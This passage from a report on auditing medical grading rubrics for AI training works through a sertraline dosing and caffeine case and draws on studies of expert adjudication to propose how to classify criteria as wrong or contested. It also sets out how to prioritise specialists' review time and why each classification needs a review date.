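- +5 for suggesting caffeine to counteract drowsiness
- −9 for recommending more caffeine while breastfeeding

When it is unclear whether a criterion is wrong or contested, a reviewer can ask four questions in order: whether the wording conflicts, whether the facts are settled, whether a difference in scope explains the conflict, and whether a reasoned dispute remains. This sequence is a synthesis that starts with the checks that take the least effort, and nobody has tested it as a procedure.

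The wording conflicts, though less than it seems. An answer that suggests asking the psychiatrist about a split dose earns 7 points and avoids the 10-point penalty. An answer that suggests skipping a dose without mentioning the psychiatrist earns 7 and loses 10. The −8 criterion causes a separate problem, because an answer that tells her to see a provider before every change avoids one penalty but incurs another.

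The facts about skipping doses are fairly clear. The label published by the FDA, the US drug regulator, lists a daily dose for depression and advises reducing the dose gradually when stopping. According to the label text on PrescriberPoint, half of the drug leaves the body in about 24 hours, so if she skips a dose, the level in her blood will fall to about half its usual daily low before the next one. Nothing in the label supports skipping doses to relieve fatigue.

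Splitting is different because the daily total stays the same. LactMed, a US government database on drugs and breastfeeding, describes a mother who took 25 mg in the morning and 50 mg at night. That one case shows that people do take split doses, but it doesn't show that splitting relieves grogginess.

A difference in scope doesn't justify the advice to skip doses. The label includes an intermittent schedule only for premenstrual dysphoric disorder, a severe premenstrual condition, and that schedule follows the menstrual cycle, not the patient's fatigue. Protecting the baby isn't a good reason to skip doses either, since LactMed reports that very little of the drug reaches breast milk. Scope does explain the whole conflict over caffeine. A little may help with drowsiness and a lot may affect the baby, so both criteria can be kept once they specify an amount.

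The remaining, narrower dispute is about how much a patient may change on her own. One clinician might let her move her daily dose from morning to evening without asking anyone, while another might want her to call first because she has recently been seriously depressed. Both views deserve consideration, so the −8 criterion and the part of the −10 criterion that covers timing may be contested. Rewarding the suggestion to skip a dose is wrong, and the points for splitting should be suspended until somebody gives a good reason for them.

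The Japanese physicians reached a simpler result. GPT-5.5 had flagged the conflict, but the first specialist adopted its draft with the conflict still in it. One of the two independent reviewers then asked to change the +7 to a penalty, because patients who stop an antidepressant on their own risk withdrawal and relapse. It became −10 in the final review. For caffeine, the physicians added a limit of about 200 to 300 mg a day, or two to three cups of coffee.

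Their reason supports penalizing advice to skip doses, but it hardly applies to splitting. The table compares their change with deleting the +7 criterion, assuming that its wording stayed the same and the original −10 criterion remained.

| Answer | Original rubric | +7 changed to −10 | +7 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests skipping a dose when tired, without mentioning the psychiatrist | −3 | −20 | −10 |
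| Suggests asking the psychiatrist about splitting the dose if fatigue builds up | +7 | −10 | 0 |
| Doesn't mention changing doses | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The physicians' change makes the worst answer score lowest, but it penalizes the same fault twice and takes 10 points from an answer that refers the patient to her psychiatrist. Deleting the criterion avoids both problems. A specialist could then use the 7 points to reward a sound answer to her actual question, which was when to take her daily dose.

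### Which disputes end when experts exchange reasons

If a dispute remains after the first three questions, specialists need to hear each other's reasons. Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, studied 36 sleep technologists who did this in panels of three. The members of each panel first worked alone, sorting 30-second segments of overnight recordings into five stages of sleep and wakefulness. The panels were not unanimous on 4,543 of 10,349 segments (44%).

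The panel members then took turns reviewing the disputed segments. Each saw the others' votes and reasons under pseudonyms, cited at least one rule from the scoring guideline, and stated how far the recording met that rule's conditions. After one turn each, 1,667 disputes (37%) remained.

The exchange therefore ended nearly two-thirds of the disputes. The other 37% may also have been resolvable, because the first expert never had a chance to respond to the reasons the other two gave later. Agreement didn't prove that a panel was right, because the study had no independent answer key and the later experts could have just joined the majority.

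Disputes were most likely to persist when the experts cited different features of the recording, such as slow brain waves. This is partly to be expected, since experts who choose different stages will tend to cite different features. Still, having experts state their premises shows where they disagree. In the sertraline case, they might disagree about whether skipping one dose is as risky as stopping the drug.

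*Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) reports an earlier experiment in which crowd workers could declare a dispute irresolvable. They judged whether product reviews were sarcastic, and whether sentences stated that a person had lived or died in a particular place. They discussed their disagreements in writing, then voted again without seeing each other's new votes.

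Groups were less likely to agree when members blamed the dispute on personal taste, vague definitions or contradictory evidence. For sentences with a known answer, groups that blamed missing context were more likely to agree on that answer. Discussion also made individual workers more accurate, but only showing them that others disagreed did not. Just 26 people were assigned to that comparison.

These were laypeople doing simple tasks, but Borgohain and Mariathas likewise found that HealthBench's physicians disagreed more often when context was missing. Both results support checking for missing facts about the patient before calling a criterion contested. Reviewers also need an "unresolved" option, so that pressure to agree doesn't lead them to label a contested criterion as wrong.

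### Where to spend specialists' time

Hisada and colleagues allotted an hour of physicians' time per consultation, with 30 minutes for the specialist and 15 for each of the two reviewers. At that rate, HealthBench's 5,000 conversations would take about 5,000 hours. Checking a rubric may be quicker than adapting it for another country, but a developer with several large collections still has to decide what to check first.

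A criterion should come early if it has a strong influence on training and if a check could change what the developer does with it. For criteria in the same rubric, this influence, or pull, is roughly proportional to

size of the points × *p* × (1 − *p*)

where *p* is the share of rollouts that meet the criterion. The benefit of a conclusive check is the loss it would avoid. With the losses above, and ignoring contested criteria for simplicity, that is 0.2 for a criterion with a 2% chance of being wrong and 1.5 for one with a 15% chance. It stays at 2 between 20% and 80%, then falls again because the developer already knows enough to correct the criterion.

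The table ranks four invented criteria by multiplying pull by benefit.

| Subject of the criterion | Points | Rollouts that meet it | Chance it is wrong | Pull | Benefit of a check | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose of a drug | 7 | 50% | 15% | 1.75 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Name of a local service | 3 | 50% | 40% | 0.75 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Calling for help | 10 | 40% | 2% | 2.40 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Emergency number | 10 | 98% | 30% | 0.20 | 2 | 0.4 |

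The emergency number comes last because nearly every rollout meets that criterion. But the policy may already have learned a mistake from training, so the developer should measure *p* on rollouts from before training. A criterion that appears in many rubrics should also rank higher. No study has tested this formula on real rubrics.

The chance that a criterion is wrong is the hardest figure to estimate. Simple features such as length and wording give little help in predicting which cases physicians will disagree on. A program that Borgohain and Mariathas built using these features ranked a disputed case above an undisputed one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A method based on the meaning of the text did no better than guessing.

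General ratings of difficulty didn't help much in the Japanese project either. GPT-5.5 estimated how much work each rubric would need, but its estimate matched the first physician's for only 33 of 79 rubrics, so the physicians reviewed every case in full. Its specific objections were more useful. In four of the five cases it flagged for human review, a physician later revised or deleted the disputed criterion. Five cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they suggest starting with objections that identify a particular fault.

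Specialists should also spend part of their time, perhaps a tenth, reviewing criteria chosen at random. Otherwise they will rarely examine mistakes that the models share with the rubric's authors, because no model will flag those mistakes.

### Who decides, and what to record

A criterion's author should explain it, but someone other than the author and the person who objected to it should make the final decision. In the sertraline case, physicians who had not prepared the Japanese version made the correction. JHealthBench-L didn't fully separate the roles, because one physician took part in both the annotation and the final review.

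The definitions of wrong and contested criteria suggest a standard of evidence for each. To call a criterion wrong, the decider needs either its author to concede on factual grounds or a source that a second specialist has read and found to apply to the task. To call it contested, the decider needs at least one informed specialist on each side whose reasons hold up against the other's objections. If the evidence meets neither standard by a set deadline, the criterion stays suspended and goes to a new panel. These rules are a proposal, and nobody has compared them with a simple majority vote.

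There is some support for keeping panel members anonymous. Before their main study, Schaekermann and colleagues watched three sleep technologists discuss cases in person and by video. The discussions sometimes favoured the most dominant member or the one who seemed most expert. The researchers therefore hid identities in the online version, but they didn't compare anonymous panels with named ones.

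Whoever decides should also record the losing side's best reasons, its sources, and what new evidence would reopen the question. Schaekermann and colleagues wrote guideline rules in the form "if these conditions hold, choose this stage", and had experts mark which conditions they thought were met. *Capturing Expert Arguments from Medical Adjudication Discussions in a Machine-readable Format* (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019) describes how to store such arguments so that software can use them. If a claim later turns out to be false, a developer could then find every decision that relied on it.

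People can learn from these records too. *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (2020) describes an experiment with ten eye-care professionals who were not specialists. Those who saw specialists' discussions as well as their own errors understood the reasons for the correct diagnosis better than those who saw only their errors. Because Hisada and colleagues have published their physicians' reasons from every stage, an outsider can see that the reason for penalizing skipped doses doesn't apply to split doses.

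### Why a classification needs a review date

In 1997, doctors had little evidence about whether women taking sertraline could safely breastfeed. *Sertraline and Norsertraline Levels in Three Breastfed Infants* (1997) explains that patients tolerated sertraline and similar drugs better than older antidepressants, but that researchers had far more data on how much of the older drugs reached the baby. A criterion that penalized telling a mother she could breastfeed while taking sertraline would have been contested. One doctor could have defended it because of the missing data, while another could have opposed it because of the benefits of breastfeeding and of a drug the mother could tolerate.

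The question is now largely settled. LactMed's *Sertraline* entry, revised in August 2026, describes low levels of the drug in milk and no developmental harm in children followed for up to five years. In one study, researchers estimated that a fully breastfed baby would receive about 0.5% of the mother's dose, adjusted for weight. Most authoritative reviewers now consider sertraline a preferred antidepressant during breastfeeding. The 1997 criterion would therefore be wrong today for a healthy baby born at term. A corrected criterion would still need an exception for some premature babies, because the drug can occasionally build up in those who break it down slowly.

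Classifications can also change in the other direction, for example when a new trial casts doubt on advice that everyone accepted. Hisada and colleagues recommend periodic maintenance for this reason, citing Japan's 2025 guidelines on high blood pressure and its vaccination policy for 2026. A developer can set a review date for each classification and bring it forward when a guideline, drug label or law changes. If the record includes each source's revision date, a program can check for newer versions and send criteria that rely on an updated source back to a specialist. A new version alone doesn't justify suspending a criterion, since most revisions won't affect it.
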